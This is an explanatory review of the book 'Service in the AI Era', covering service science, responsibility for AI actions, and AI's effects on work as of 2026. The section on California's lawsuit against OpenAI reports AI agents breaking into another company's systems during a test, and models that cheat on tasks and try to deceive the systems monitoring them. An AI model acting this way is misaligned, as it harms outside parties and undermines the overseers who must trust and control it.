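# "Service in the AI Era" by Spohrer, Maglio, Vargo and Warg: its claims and its reception

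## What is the book, and what does it mean by "service"?

*Service in the AI Era* (2022) is a short book for general readers about how artificial intelligence (AI) may change how people and organisations serve one another. Its authors, Jim Spohrer, Paul Maglio, Stephen Vargo and Markus Warg, belong to a research community that studies all kinds of service, from hospitals and banks to software and city government. They argue that AI can improve service for everyone, and that the outcome depends on how wisely "responsible actors" (people, businesses, universities and governments) invest in skills and in better models.

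### Authors, publication and layout

The book's subtitle, *Science, Logic, and Architecture Perspectives*, reflects its authors' established work. Spohrer, a retired IBM executive, and Maglio, a professor of management and cognitive science at the University of California, Merced, helped found service science at IBM in the early 2000s. Vargo, a marketing professor at the University of Hawaiʻi, worked with Robert Lusch to develop service-dominant logic, the theory that service, not goods, is the basis of all exchange. In 2015 Warg, who teaches leadership and service design at Wedel, near Hamburg, published Service Dominant Architecture, a scheme for organising a business and its computer systems around service.

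Business Expert Press of New York published the 154-page book on 26 August 2022. It is part of a series that Spohrer edits with Haluk Demirkan. The series grew out of the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals, which Spohrer co-founded, so the book is a community's introduction to its own work rather than an outsider's survey.

Four parts cover AI, science, logic and architecture. Each has three very short chapters, the last of which is a set of questions. The chapter on service science is the longest at six pages, and the opening chapter on AI is two. The main text ends on page 58, after a ten-page return to AI and a brief conclusion. About 45 pages of end notes and 18 pages of references follow, so the supporting matter is longer than the main text.

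The publisher's free sample contains the prologue, the introduction and Chapter 1. Readers must buy the book for the rest, including the chapters on the three perspectives. But the authors have also explained each perspective in free papers, which give more detail than chapters of four to six pages could.

### Service, value cocreation and service systems

IBM had a commercial reason to want a science of service. Service revenue had come to dominate its business, as Spohrer (2023) recalls in *Service in the humanity-centered AI era*, while university departments of marketing, operations and engineering each studied only a narrow part of the subject. Spohrer and Maglio (2008), in *The Emergence of Service Science*, described a similar shift towards service revenue at large manufacturers. Economists offered little help because they counted as service whatever remained after farming and manufacturing,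 a remainder that made up 70 to 80 per cent of output and employment in developed countries. *Succeeding through service innovation* (2008), a white paper the University of Cambridge wrote with IBM, gave the new field the task of finding the principles behind complex service systems and using them to build better ones.

The book defines service as "the application of resources (e.g., knowledge) for the benefit of another". The economist T. P. Hill's 1977 definition required a change in the condition of a person or a good, which someone else brings about with prior agreement. Maglio (2017), in *New Directions in Service Science*, combined the two approaches and equated service with value cocreation, meaning useful change that results from deliberate action by several parties, with both provider and customer contributing to the value.

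A service system is an arrangement of people, technology, information and organisations that gives and gets service. The smallest is a single person, but a family, firm, university or city can also be one. In *The Service System Is the Basic Abstraction of Service Science*, Maglio, Vargo and colleagues (2008) say that a service system must be able to improve another system by applying its resources, and to improve itself by acquiring resources from outside. They sort these resources into four kinds, according to whether each is physical and whether the law gives it rights or treats it as property. A visit to a doctor, one of the book's everyday examples, involves all four.

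| Resource | Physical? | Legal standing | In a visit to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Hold rights | Patient, doctor, nurse |
| Organisations | No | Hold rights | Clinic, insurer |
| Technology | Yes | Property | Stethoscope, scanner |
| Shared information | No | Treated as property | Medical record, treatment guidelines |

Maglio and colleagues divide a service interaction into a proposal, an agreement and a realisation. Suppose a patient with a chest infection describes the symptoms to a doctor and asks for help. The doctor applies years of training, listens to the chest and proposes a week of antibiotics. This offer is a value proposition, in which the doctor promises competent care but cannot promise a cure. The patient agrees by consenting to the treatment. Most of the realisation then happens at home, where the patient has to take the tablets on time and go back to the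 doctor if the fever persists.

The benefit of care depends heavily on the patient. If the patient forgets to mention an allergy, or stops the tablets after two days, the treatment may not help, even though the doctor has applied the same skill. The exchange also has to leave the doctor better off, usually through a fee. "Service in the AI Era" therefore uses the term "cocreation", whereas people ordinarily say that the doctor "delivers" care.

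Maglio and colleagues keep this broad definition from covering every human contact by listing ten ways an interaction can end, only one of which is a successfully realised service. A proposal may be misunderstood or refused. An agreed treatment may fail through no one's fault, or lead to a dispute that the parties may or may not settle. A friendly word in the waiting room is welcome but is not a service interaction, and stealing a patient's wallet is a crime. Outsiders can also object to a deal that benefits both buyer and seller. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner is selling to an organisation that resettles refugee families, and the neighbours sue because they fear their own houses will lose value.

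Maglio and colleagues define value as an improvement in a system, judged either by the system itself or by how well the system fits its environment. These two tests can conflict. A patient with a virus may insist on antibiotics, get them and go home satisfied, although the drug does nothing for the illness and adds to bacterial resistance. The visit created value in the patient's own judgment, but probably not by the second test. In 2017, Maglio also came to doubt whether cocreation still describes service when one party is an autonomous machine, since a self-driving car gains nothing from the trip.

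### Four kinds of model

The book connects its three perspectives through the idea of a model, which Spohrer and colleagues describe as the way people simplify complex systems whose many parts interact and change. Science supplies models of the world. Logic, as the book uses the term, concerns the models in people's minds, and architecture concerns the models that organisations build into their structures and cultures. The publisher's description adds AI models as a fourth kind, which people need to be able to trust. Spohrer later summarised the book's aim as building better models of the world "into machines, into people, and into organizations".

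In the doctor's case, medical research provides a model of how infections spread and respond to drugs. The patient may think doctors fix people much as mechanics fix cars, and a patient with that mental model is less likely to finish the tablets. The clinic's model is built into its booking system, its division of labour and its rules on who may see a record. A diagnostic program would add another model, learned from data. The best reason for treating the perspectives together is that an improvement in one model can be wasted if the others stay the same.

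The shared word "model" obscures the fact that the three kinds of model are judged differently. Researchers can test a scientific model against observation. A way of thinking about exchange is better or worse mainly for a particular purpose, and an organisation's architecture is judged by how well it works in practice.

### Science: four principles of service systems

Maglio and Spohrer condensed their science into four principles in a 2013 paper, *A service science perspective on business model innovation*. In plain words they are:

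1. Service systems combine four kinds of resource (people, technology, organisations and information) and rearrange them over time.
2. They work out value with regard to the concerns of several stakeholders, such as customers, providers, authorities and competitors.
3. When two of them accept a value proposition, they change who has access to whose resources.
4. They value things and coordinate their actions through symbols, such as language, prices and contracts.

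The third principle is the least obvious, but medical treatment illustrates it. A patient who consents to treatment gives the doctor access to their body and medical history, and the doctor gives the patient access to expertise and the power to prescribe. Neither buys the other's resources outright. Businesses often write down the terms of such an exchange. SEBoK's *Fundamentals of Services*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, treats service-level agreements as the conditions for exchanging access.

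The rearrangement in the first principle also involves technology. According to Maglio and Lim (2016), service systems change when capabilities move to a new place, often by being embedded in technology. A home test kit, for instance, moves part of a testing capability from the laboratory to the patient. By October 2022, the field had widened its focus from single service systems to populations of them. The slides on service-science.info (2022) list "ecology" as the field's top concept, meaning the large-scale interaction of many types of service system, with their rights and responsibilities.

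These principles work better as a vocabulary than as laws. An observer can use them to decide what to look for in a hospital or a bank, but it is hard to think of an observation that would refute any of them. In 2008, Maglio and colleagues did suggest measuring a service system's quality by counting how its interactions end and tracking the share that succeed. They noted that a rising share across a population might equally show that the population was losing its ability to innovate, and they thought it was too early to tell whether the service system would prove a useful abstraction.

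### Logic: service-dominant and goods-dominant thinking

Vargo and Lusch contrast service-dominant logic with an older view, which they call goods-dominant logic. In the older view, a firm makes units of output and puts value into them during production. The firm is most efficient when it standardises the product, makes it away from the customer and stores it until someone buys it. Services (in the plural) then look like inferior goods because they can't be stored.

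Maglio and colleagues trace this view to Adam Smith. Smith began with labour, the use of mental and physical skill, as the source of a nation's wealth, which is close to the service view. But he wanted to explain how nations grew richer in the eighteenth century, when they did so mainly by exporting manufactured goods. He therefore called labour that produced such goods "productive" and all other labour "unproductive", however useful it was. Later economists objected to the distinction, but most kept using it.

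Service-dominant logic holds that people exchange service for service, and that money and goods only make this harder to see. An antibiotic tablet, for example, carries the knowledge of chemists to a patient who will never meet them. The most important resources are "operant" ones, such as skill and knowledge, which act on other things, rather than "operand" ones, such as raw materials, which have to be acted upon. A firm can offer a value proposition but cannot deliver value, because value arises in use and the beneficiary determines it.

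The furniture company IKEA is a standard example. Ing (2014), in *From Environmental Structure to Service Systems Thinking*, takes it from the management writers Richard Normann and Rafael Ramírez, who argued that IKEA wants its customers to create value rather than consume it. IKEA designs the furniture and organises its manufacture and distribution, a parent pays for it, and a family enjoys it for years. The family's enjoyment is separate from the profit IKEA makes on the day of the sale.

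Ing also objects that if goods are merely vehicles for service, then "everything is a service", and the word can no longer distinguish a consultation from a tablet. Ing prefers the term "offering", meaning something with physical, service and personal content. Vargo and Lusch could reply that they use the singular, "service", for a process and the plural, "services", for a type of product. That answers the charge of confusion, but a manager choosing between selling equipment and selling its maintenance will still need the narrower word.

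In 2008 the theory had ten premises, one of which was that the customer always cocreates value. Vargo and Lusch (2016), in *Service-Dominant Logic*, instead described value as arising among "multiple actors, including the beneficiary", which can include insurers, regulators and families. A further axiom held that shared rules and norms coordinate these actors. Vargo, Wieland and Akaka (2026), in *Service-Dominant Logic in the AI Era*, urge marketing and service researchers to adopt a broader view of intelligence, as something that arises across interacting groups. Maglio and colleagues, themselves proponents of the theory, call it a mindset or lens from which a theory and a science had yet to be built.

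### Architecture: Warg's five systems

Service Dominant Architecture is the attempt to turn that mindset into something a company can install. Weiß, Warg and Zolnowski, in *Mastering Digital Transformation with Service Dominant Architecture*, start from a problem common among insurers. Their older computer systems record policies and payments reliably, but they are rigid and closed off from one another, which makes it slow to launch a new service or bring in a partner. The architecture adds a layer on top and leaves the old systems in place. Warg (2022), in *Fostering Actor Engagement Through Human Centered Service Design (HCSD)*, divides the layer into five systems:

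- The system of interaction connects customers, providers and others in real time.
- The system of participation brings in the capabilities and services of outside partners.
- The system of operant resources builds and combines the company's own important capabilities. Weiß and colleagues compare it to a workbench.
- The data lake collects what the company learns from its interactions, so that it can understand its customers better.
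- The system of institutions, or service catalogue, holds the rules that coordinate everyone and govern access to capabilities.

Warg's example is the German insurer SIGNAL IDUNA, which applied the architecture to claims. Customers who report storm damage expect a quick answer, but a flood can produce thousands of reports at once, far more than a company can handle by hiring call-centre staff. SIGNAL IDUNA built its claims service from separate modules. Standard interfaces let outside partners connect to it, and cloud computing lets it grow with demand. In such a system, the customer's report comes in through the system of interaction, a payment or assistance firm joins through the system of participation, and the catalogue determines what each may see and do. Warg writes that the arrangement proved its worth when the storm system "Bernd" caused severe flooding in Germany.

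Warg gives no figures for this and cites only a trade-magazine article and a web page of SDA SE, a company that offers claims-handling systems of this type. Weiß and colleagues report that at an unnamed German insurer with about 12,000 employees, an application takes five minutes instead of six days with a digital assistant for personal care. The saving is large, but it comes from one company, in a study that the architecture's inventor co-wrote, with no comparison firm that had digitised the same form in another way. The case shows that a company can build a working service on Warg's plan, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from the plan and how much from replacing a slow process with software.

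## What part does AI play in service, and who answers for what it does?

The German insurer's faster application process is the kind of gain that the book's first chapter classes as automation. The chapter describes two camps in AI research that date back to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth where the field got its name. The automation camp wanted machines that could do what people do, and imagined one that could imitate a person well enough to fool judges. The augmentation camp wanted people to become more capable by working with machines, and imagined "super-professionals" who could solve problems beyond the best minds of the day.

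Machines made farming and manufacturing far more productive in the 1800s and 1900s, and the automation camp hopes AI will do the same for the work of doctors, teachers and lawyers. Spohrer and colleagues expect automation to raise productivity, by making routine work faster and cheaper, and augmentation to raise quality and creativity. They call the two "sides of the same coin" because both can improve service and extend it to more people.

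A program that reads chest scans shows why automation and augmentation are hard to separate. The same program automates work if a clinic lets it clear normal scans that no doctor sees, and augments a doctor who uses it for a second opinion. Neither use guarantees that patients benefit, since a clinic could also use the program to cut staff and keep the savings. In their introduction, Spohrer and colleagues admit that change has often helped some people while making life much worse for others. They also ask whether AI will be a bicycle for the mind, which strengthens the rider, or a car, which goes further but leaves the driver less able to walk. A young doctor who never learns to read a scan unaided would be an example of the car's effect. The authors leave the question open, but think the answer depends on the values that nations, businesses and individuals embrace.

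### X+AI: an AI for each side

The book uses the term "X+AI" for augmentation extended to every economic actor. Each actor X, whether a customer, an employee, a learner or a whole platform, gets an AI that boosts its abilities. In the book's modest example, many people used Zoom's automatic meeting notes during the pandemic, which saved them from writing their own and left a searchable record.

Spohrer and colleagues then ask readers to consider "customer + AI", not only the provider's AI. They expect the tools employers give their staff may eventually reach customers, who will use them to serve themselves. In a clinic, the doctor might have an AI that writes up the consultation, while the patient has one that explains the notes at home and suggests questions for the next visit. This fits the idea of value cocreation well, because a better-prepared patient contributes more to the treatment.

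The authors also expect platform owners, who compete for both workers and customers, to coordinate their investments in AI for the two groups. This is convenient when both sides want the same thing, but a customer disputing a bill has reason to doubt advice from an AI supplied by the company that billed them.

### What makes an actor responsible

In its prologue, "Service in the AI Era" argues that service depends on responsible actors who "consciously make and keep mutually beneficial promises". These actors also have rights of access to the resources they need to keep those promises. In his 2023 talk, Spohrer added legal status as a third attribute. A clinic has all three attributes, and its scanner has none. The clinic promises competent care, has the right to use its building and equipment, and can be sued by its patients.

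For now, AI counts as a tool, like the scanner. Spohrer called it "a tool (i.e., resource)" in 2023 and described using it that way himself. When someone emailed him for a short blog post on AI upskilling, he spent about ten minutes having ChatGPT write an essay and then a prompt for the image generator DALL-E. He found the essay bland and rewrote the post from scratch. His rule is to check whatever the AI produces, never pass it off as his own, and state which tools and prompts he used. This is a good rule for a blog post, but it is hard to follow when an AI does more than a person has time to check.

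Spohrer and colleagues expect AI to become more than a tool eventually. They write in the prologue that it may enable "virtual humans (of a sort)" who can take responsibility for their own actions, and that some people expect this by about 2060. They already describe organisations as "virtual human actors", so their terms allow for a responsible actor without a body.

### From tool to mediator

Spohrer (2021) described the path between the two most clearly in a keynote from before the book, *Service innovation roadmaps and responsible entities learning*. He imagined smartphone apps "growing up" over forty years into digital workers with speech, human-like memories and social skills. They would begin as tools and become assistants, collaborators, coaches and finally mediators. The mediator is the only role for which Spohrer specified what people would delegate. They would trust it to negotiate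 and to make certain decisions for them. The other rows of this table are based on the ordinary meanings of the role names, with a patient as the example.

| Step | What the person delegates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A single operation | Looking up the side effects of a drug |
| Assistant | A whole task, on instruction | Booking the appointment the patient asked for |
| Collaborator | A share of joint work | Preparing a history of the illness together |
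| Coach | Watching progress and giving advice | Noticing missed tablets and urging the patient to resume |
| Mediator | Negotiation and certain decisions | Agreeing a date and a price with the clinic |

The steps differ in more than how much authority the AI has. A coach decides nothing and may do less on its own than an assistant, but it can influence the person's choices far more. The mediator is a bigger change because someone outside the partnership now relies on what the AI has agreed. In the book's terms, the AI is making promises, as responsible actors do, although it has no legal standing and someone else has to keep them.

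There was no ready legal answer to this question when Spohrer gave the keynote. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, explained that under German law a software agent could not be liable for breach of contract because it lacked the legal capacity to act. If its operator could show that they had not broken any obligation of their own, no one was liable and the other party bore the loss. A clinic that had kept a surgeon free because of what a patient's mediator told it might therefore have had no one to claim compensation from. Spohrer assigns every mediator to a person or organisation but doesn't say whether they must answer for its mistakes.

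The dangers Spohrer names come from how people use AI. They may lose skills by relying on it to make life easier, and some will use it to get what they want at others' expense. But he also expects mediators to offer better access to expertise and more productive collaboration.

### Digital twins and the privacy problem

A mediator needs information about people to act well for them, and Spohrer relies on digital twins to provide it. He defined a digital twin in 2023 as a synchronised, interactive model that holds the current state and history of something and can make predictions about it. Manufacturers use digital twins to predict the state of equipment. A patient's twin might combine this morning's temperature with ten years of medical records and predict whether the patient will finish a course of tablets. Spohrer wrote in 2021 that mediators would in some ways know people better than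 people know themselves.

He also acknowledged in 2023 that most online platforms were already building twins of their users to predict what they might want, and that this creates "privacy and other potential harms". For these harms, he cites an article on Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political campaigns. He leaves it to responsible actors to learn to build twins ethically, and does not say what that would require.

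In *We get the future we invest in*, a 2022 service-science.info post about the book, Spohrer describes every customer as a cocreator who contributes data to AI models, and accepts that people often do so unintentionally. But the authors' own account of service depends on agreement, and people who contribute unintentionally have not agreed to anything, so "cocreator" overstates their role. Whoever controls the twin also benefits from it. A platform can use an accurate model of a customer to find a suitable product, or to work out the highest price the customer will pay.

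### What would an AI need to qualify?

The book treats businesses as responsible actors although they have no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings, so it is reasonable to ask why an AI could not be one too. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argued that a well-organised company pursues goals based on what it takes to be true, and that social scientists cannot explain its behaviour well without treating it as an agent. He argued that the same holds for sophisticated AI, and that a company is in effect an AI that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

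List wanted to prevent "responsibility gaps", in which an agent does harm and the people involved cannot bear all the responsibility for it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the legal proceedings that followed held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap. List thought similar gaps could arise when an AI system caused harm even though everyone who built, approved and operated it had been careful.

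The wish to close a gap does not make something responsible, or people could blame hurricanes. List therefore set three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its choices.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

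Companies can meet these conditions through, for example, compliance departments and ethics committees. In 2021, List thought that AI did not yet meet them, but saw no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent it from doing so. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) described AI with something like the flexibility of human intelligence as "increasingly becoming a reality". He did not try to settle whether any current system has free will, which many people consider necessary for moral responsibility.

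List's conditions expose two weaknesses in the book's account. We can learn little about an actor from its legal status, because lawmakers can grant that status to whatever they choose, as Waltermann points out. An AI could acquire it without getting any better at keeping promises. The prologue also requires responsible actors to make their promises "consciously", which, read strictly, would exclude companies as well as AI. List avoids this problem because he doesn't consider consciousness necessary for responsibility, only for mattering morally in one's own right.

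He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its liability, is fit to be held responsible, with assets or insurance to back this up. Where no one can build a moral AI, he suggests that owners or operators might have to pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault. He would consider limited legal personhood for AI if it served human interests, but argues that this would not excuse an AI's makers, just as a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors.

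Michael Da Silva replied in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* that List asks too much. Medical AI could reduce misdiagnosis long before anyone knows how to make it moral, and regulators can check its performance and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Da Silva also thinks the comparison between AI and companies fails, because a company consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to take on legal responsibility for it. An AI has no such members, and the programmers of a system that keeps learning may lose contact with it once it is on the market. If the developer has to pay, that is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the AI's own agency adds nothing to it. For medicine, Da Silva prefers a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate patients without blaming people who were careful.

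List had anticipated part of this. He accepted that people make up a company but only cause an AI to exist, but argued that what matters is whether the whole can respond to moral reasons, however it does so. That is a fair answer to whether AI could ever be responsible. Da Silva has the stronger case on how to deal with AI today, since an AI without money of its own cannot compensate anyone. But his insurance scheme would give developers little reason to prevent further errors unless their premiums rose with the harm they caused.

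Other writers also doubt that companies are a good model. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, concluded that corporate and AI responsibility differ too much for one to guide the other. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), AI can take part in commerce without legal personhood, which could let engineers "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control". Waltermann answers that worry by arguing that the law can hold both an AI and the people behind it responsible. This is possible, but a patient who can already sue the developer gains little from being able to sue a program with no assets.

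### California looks to the developer

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. He holds the company responsible, rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes it a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

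OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since the incident it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The state's claims are allegations for the court to decide.

Whether the incident leaves a responsibility gap may depend largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). If the state is right, there is no gap, because the company would be answering for its own decisions about testing and supervision. List's problem would remain for harm that a careful developer could not have foreseen.

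The suit supports the book's view that a business must answer for the AI it uses, but it also shows that calling AI a "tool" explains little. In the complaint, Bonta describes models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the people or systems monitoring them, which a passive tool such as a scanner does not do. He can still hold the developer responsible, so someone can be legally responsible for AI even if it is not passive. The case is simpler than many in service because OpenAI both built the agents and was running them. When a clinic buys a diagnostic program that makes a mistake, a court has to divide responsibility between the clinic and the developer. Spohrer and colleagues say only that those who "develop and deploy" AI must take responsibility for its quality and for complying with regulations.

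### Trust and alignment

Most of what the book's introduction says about making AI safe is in the same passage. The authors write that customers and citizens want AI that works well with people and is demonstrably fair, unbiased, secure and explainable. They say trust, responsibility, cocreation and ethics were central to service research and relatively new to the AI community. In the prologue they add "alignment with human values and happiness" to the challenges of service innovation, and note that these values differ between cultures and change over time.

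"Service in the AI Era" comes closest to addressing alignment, the technical problem of making an AI do what people actually want, in a quotation that opens Part I. The quotation is from *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who recalls that in stories about three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. The danger is that a powerful servant may carry out a request exactly and still produce something no one wanted.

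Spohrer's 2022 post uses the same image more hopefully. He writes that AI models are like the genie in the lamp, "powerful servants designed to give us what we want", and that they learn what we want from people's collective data. He concludes that people should take care how they invest their time, effort and money. But data mostly records what people chose, which may not be what was good for them. A model that learned from patients who insisted on antibiotics for a virus would learn to offer antibiotics. Russell's warning therefore applies as much to wishes expressed through data as to spoken ones.

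The prologue, introduction and first chapter do not discuss AI systems that pursue aims of their own. A program that assesses insurance claims should be fair, secure and able to explain its decisions, but meeting those requirements does not show what an AI will do when its goal conflicts with its instructions, or whether it behaves the same way when no one is checking. The opening quotations do include a line about putting itself "to the fullest possible use" from HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the authors do not comment on it.

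## What does the book predict for work and society, and how do its predictions look in 2026?

Two of the other quotations that open Part I are about forecasting. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. The futurist Roy Amara's "law" is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Spohrer and colleagues were more cautious than Simon, writing in the prologue that near-human AI "across the board" was "still decades away". They reported three views on when AI might be able to take responsibility for its own actions, without choosing between them: around 2060, in at least ten generations, or never.

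### Computing costs and the year 2060

In his talks, Spohrer connects the date with the falling price of computing. He estimates that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 1,000-fold every 20 years, and that a machine with the computing power of a human brain will cost $1,000 by 2060. At that rate, the cost halves roughly every two years. The same machine would have cost $1 billion in 2020, which a large government could afford, and would cost $1 million in 2040, which a hospital could afford. By 2060, a household could afford one.

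Spohrer also expects cheaper computing to make people richer. In his slides for the National Academy of Engineering's *Service Systems Engineering in the Human-Centered AI Era* (2022), an online event held soon after the book came out, he links lower computing costs to higher output per employee, which "should translate into wealthier citizens".

Electricity also affects the cost. Spohrer noted in 2023 that the brain performs about a billion billion computations a second on 20 watts, while a supercomputer of that speed uses a million times more power. That is 20 megawatts, which costs about $2,000 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A $1,000 machine with the same speed and efficiency as the supercomputer would use twice its price in electricity every hour.

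The larger weakness is that the trend predicts when brain-scale hardware will be cheap, not when AI will be able to do what people do. Developers may get more from less computing, or may have the hardware long before they know how to use it. Customers also don't have to own the machine, since a company can run one large system and sell each customer a few seconds of its time.

### How capable is AI in late 2026?

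AI has advanced faster than most experts expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that superforecasters, the public and AI researchers had all underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September.

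The most striking miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a computer-checkable proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of AI's progress.

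Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a test of hacking skill by about 20 points. People seem to have done reasonably well over a few months and much worse over decades, the range that matters for a date like 2060.

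Kelly and colleagues show, however, that AI still falls short of the demanding standard of "across the board". They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when each had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

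These figures exaggerate how often AI fails in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. But small error rates matter in service, where one task often depends on another. If an insurance claim takes ten steps and an AI gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will handle only about 74 per cent of claims without a mistake. The prediction of "decades away" now looks too slow for expert reasoning, but it may still prove right for AI that a clinic or an insurer could leave unsupervised on any task a person can do.

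Spohrer's shorter forecasts are harder to judge. In his 2021 keynote, he expected that "in a decade or two" vehicles would drive themselves, robots would perform all surgery, recycling would end water shortages in cities, and government would work better. The earliest deadline is 2031, and several of the forecasts depend on voters, builders and regulators at least as much as on AI.

### Upskilling and the shape of a worker

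The authors' main answer to this change is upskilling, which means learning new skills, especially how to work with AI. The service science community has long favoured "T-shaped" professionals. The upright of the T stands for deep expertise in at least one area, and the bar stands for enough breadth to work with people from other fields. A T-shaped nurse, for example, knows wound care thoroughly and can also discuss the ward's budget with an accountant and its software with an engineer.

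In 2023, Spohrer placed this in a sequence from *The Adaptation Advantage*, a book on the future of work. When the world changed slowly, "I-shaped" workers could rely on one discipline for their whole career. Faster change called for "T-shaped" workers, and now "X-shaped" workers extend their skills with AI. He advises learners to try the tools, follow people who test new ones and publish what they find, and learn to make a case for investment. He suggests that even those who plan to take a degree first see what they can learn alone.

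The book's introduction adds "(l)earning", which means earning money while learning through apps on online platforms. Spohrer and colleagues hope that platform owners, who compete for workers, will offer them more chances to do both. For example, a translator might learn to work on legal contracts while being paid to correct an AI's drafts. But they also report the view that work is a poverty trap if it pays enough to live on but leaves nothing to invest for retirement.

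Learning alone may not be enough to get a better job. Spohrer cites the futurist Ross Dawson's suggestion that for some employers a "Google PhD", meaning expertise gained online, is becoming as good as a university one. But the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues estimate in *Workforce in motion* (2026) that roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs in the United States require credentials or certificates. They think about 11 million American workers (the range is 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. These estimates support the book's emphasis on skills, but they also suggest that many people will need a recognised qualification, which takes money and time off work.

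### Roadmaps for learning

Spohrer's tool for planning all this is the service innovation roadmap, a version of the one-page "canvas" on which businesses summarise their plans. A person, firm, university or government uses it to write down how much to invest in each of three activities. A clinic's roadmap might look like this:

- **Run:** keep routine work going and learn from what goes wrong, for example by finding out why two patients had the same appointment.
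- **Transform:** copy what works elsewhere, such as another clinic's way of sending out test results.
- **Innovate:** try something new, such as a visit for which the patient's own AI has prepared a medical history.

The idea builds on the organisational theorist James March's distinction between exploiting what one already knows and exploring what one does not. IBM used a version of it around 2000 to expand its service business. Spohrer argues that most people and organisations make these choices without noticing, and so learn less than they could. A roadmap would at least show a clinic that it was spending everything on "run". He proposes simulating millions of possible futures to compare strategies, but gives no evidence that people who keep roadmaps learn more.

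### Will people who use AI replace those who don't?

Spohrer summed up the case for upskilling on service-science.info in 2022, writing that AI will not replace service providers, but providers who use AI will replace those who don't. By February 2023 he had changed this to "trusted" providers who use AI "well and responsibly". The change matters because the first version implied that a careless adviser with a chatbot would replace a careful one without.

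The slogan is sensible advice for one worker, but it is much less reassuring about the number of jobs. Suppose ten financial advisers handle 100 cases each a year, 1,000 in total, and AI lets each of them handle 200. Five advisers can now do all the work. If only five have learned to use AI, they replace the other five, as Spohrer predicted, but the firm needs only five even if all ten have learned. All ten can stay only if the number of cases doubles. Lower prices might bring in more customers, but if demand grows by 30 per cent, there is work for only six or seven.

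The book expects customers to serve themselves with their own AI, which could also reduce demand for advisers. Richard Larson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave older examples at the same 2022 event where Spohrer showed his slogan. Cash machines took over work from bank tellers, electronic tags replaced toll collectors, and self-service replaced petrol station attendants. In each case, the work went to a machine or the customer rather than to another worker with a better tool.

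### Jobs and productivity in 2026

American employment figures from 2026 fit the worry about the total number of jobs better than they fit the slogan. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, some 1.5 million below the level projected from its 2005–2019 trend, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

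Employers mostly cut back on hiring these workers rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, likewise reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a market as hard as that of a major recession. Upskilling does little for these graduates if employers are not advertising entry-level jobs.

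It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. The report's researchers point out that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. They reached their figure of 1.5 million by assuming that the old trend would have continued. RAISE US launched with the support of about two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It exists to help workers train for an AI economy, so it has a reason to draw attention to the problem. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, sees no large effect on total employment or output so far. Both findings can be true, since 1.5 million is less than 5 per cent of the white-collar jobs expected under the old trend, and a smaller share of all jobs.

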